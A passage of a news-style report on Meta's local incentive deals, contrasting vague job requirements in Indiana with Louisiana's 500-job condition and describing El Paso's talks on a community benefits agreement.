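The state's job requirement is less clear. The Indiana Economic Development Corporation says Meta can claim its benefits "once investments are made and jobs are created", but it published minimums only for investment. Even if the full agreement includes a job minimum, Meta might lose its tax exemption for missing it but not be required to hire anyone. In Louisiana, Moneywise reported, Meta agreed to employ at least 500 people continuously in exchange for its tax breaks.

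The gifts appear to be voluntary. Meta may have signed a donation agreement for the 20 years of energy aid, but neither Meta nor the recipient has published one. The $1 billion fund is a general pledge, so Lebanon has no defined amount to claim.

El Paso, Texas, where Meta also promises up to 300 permanent jobs, is considering a more formal approach. *What does El Paso Get from Meta?* (Tricarico, 2026) reports that officials there met in September 2026 to discuss a community benefits agreement. Such agreements can turn a company's promises into contract terms that a city can enforce. Before voting on any new tax abatements Meta needs for later phases in Lebanon, the council could ask for a minimum number of jobs, a local hiring target and written terms for the gifts.
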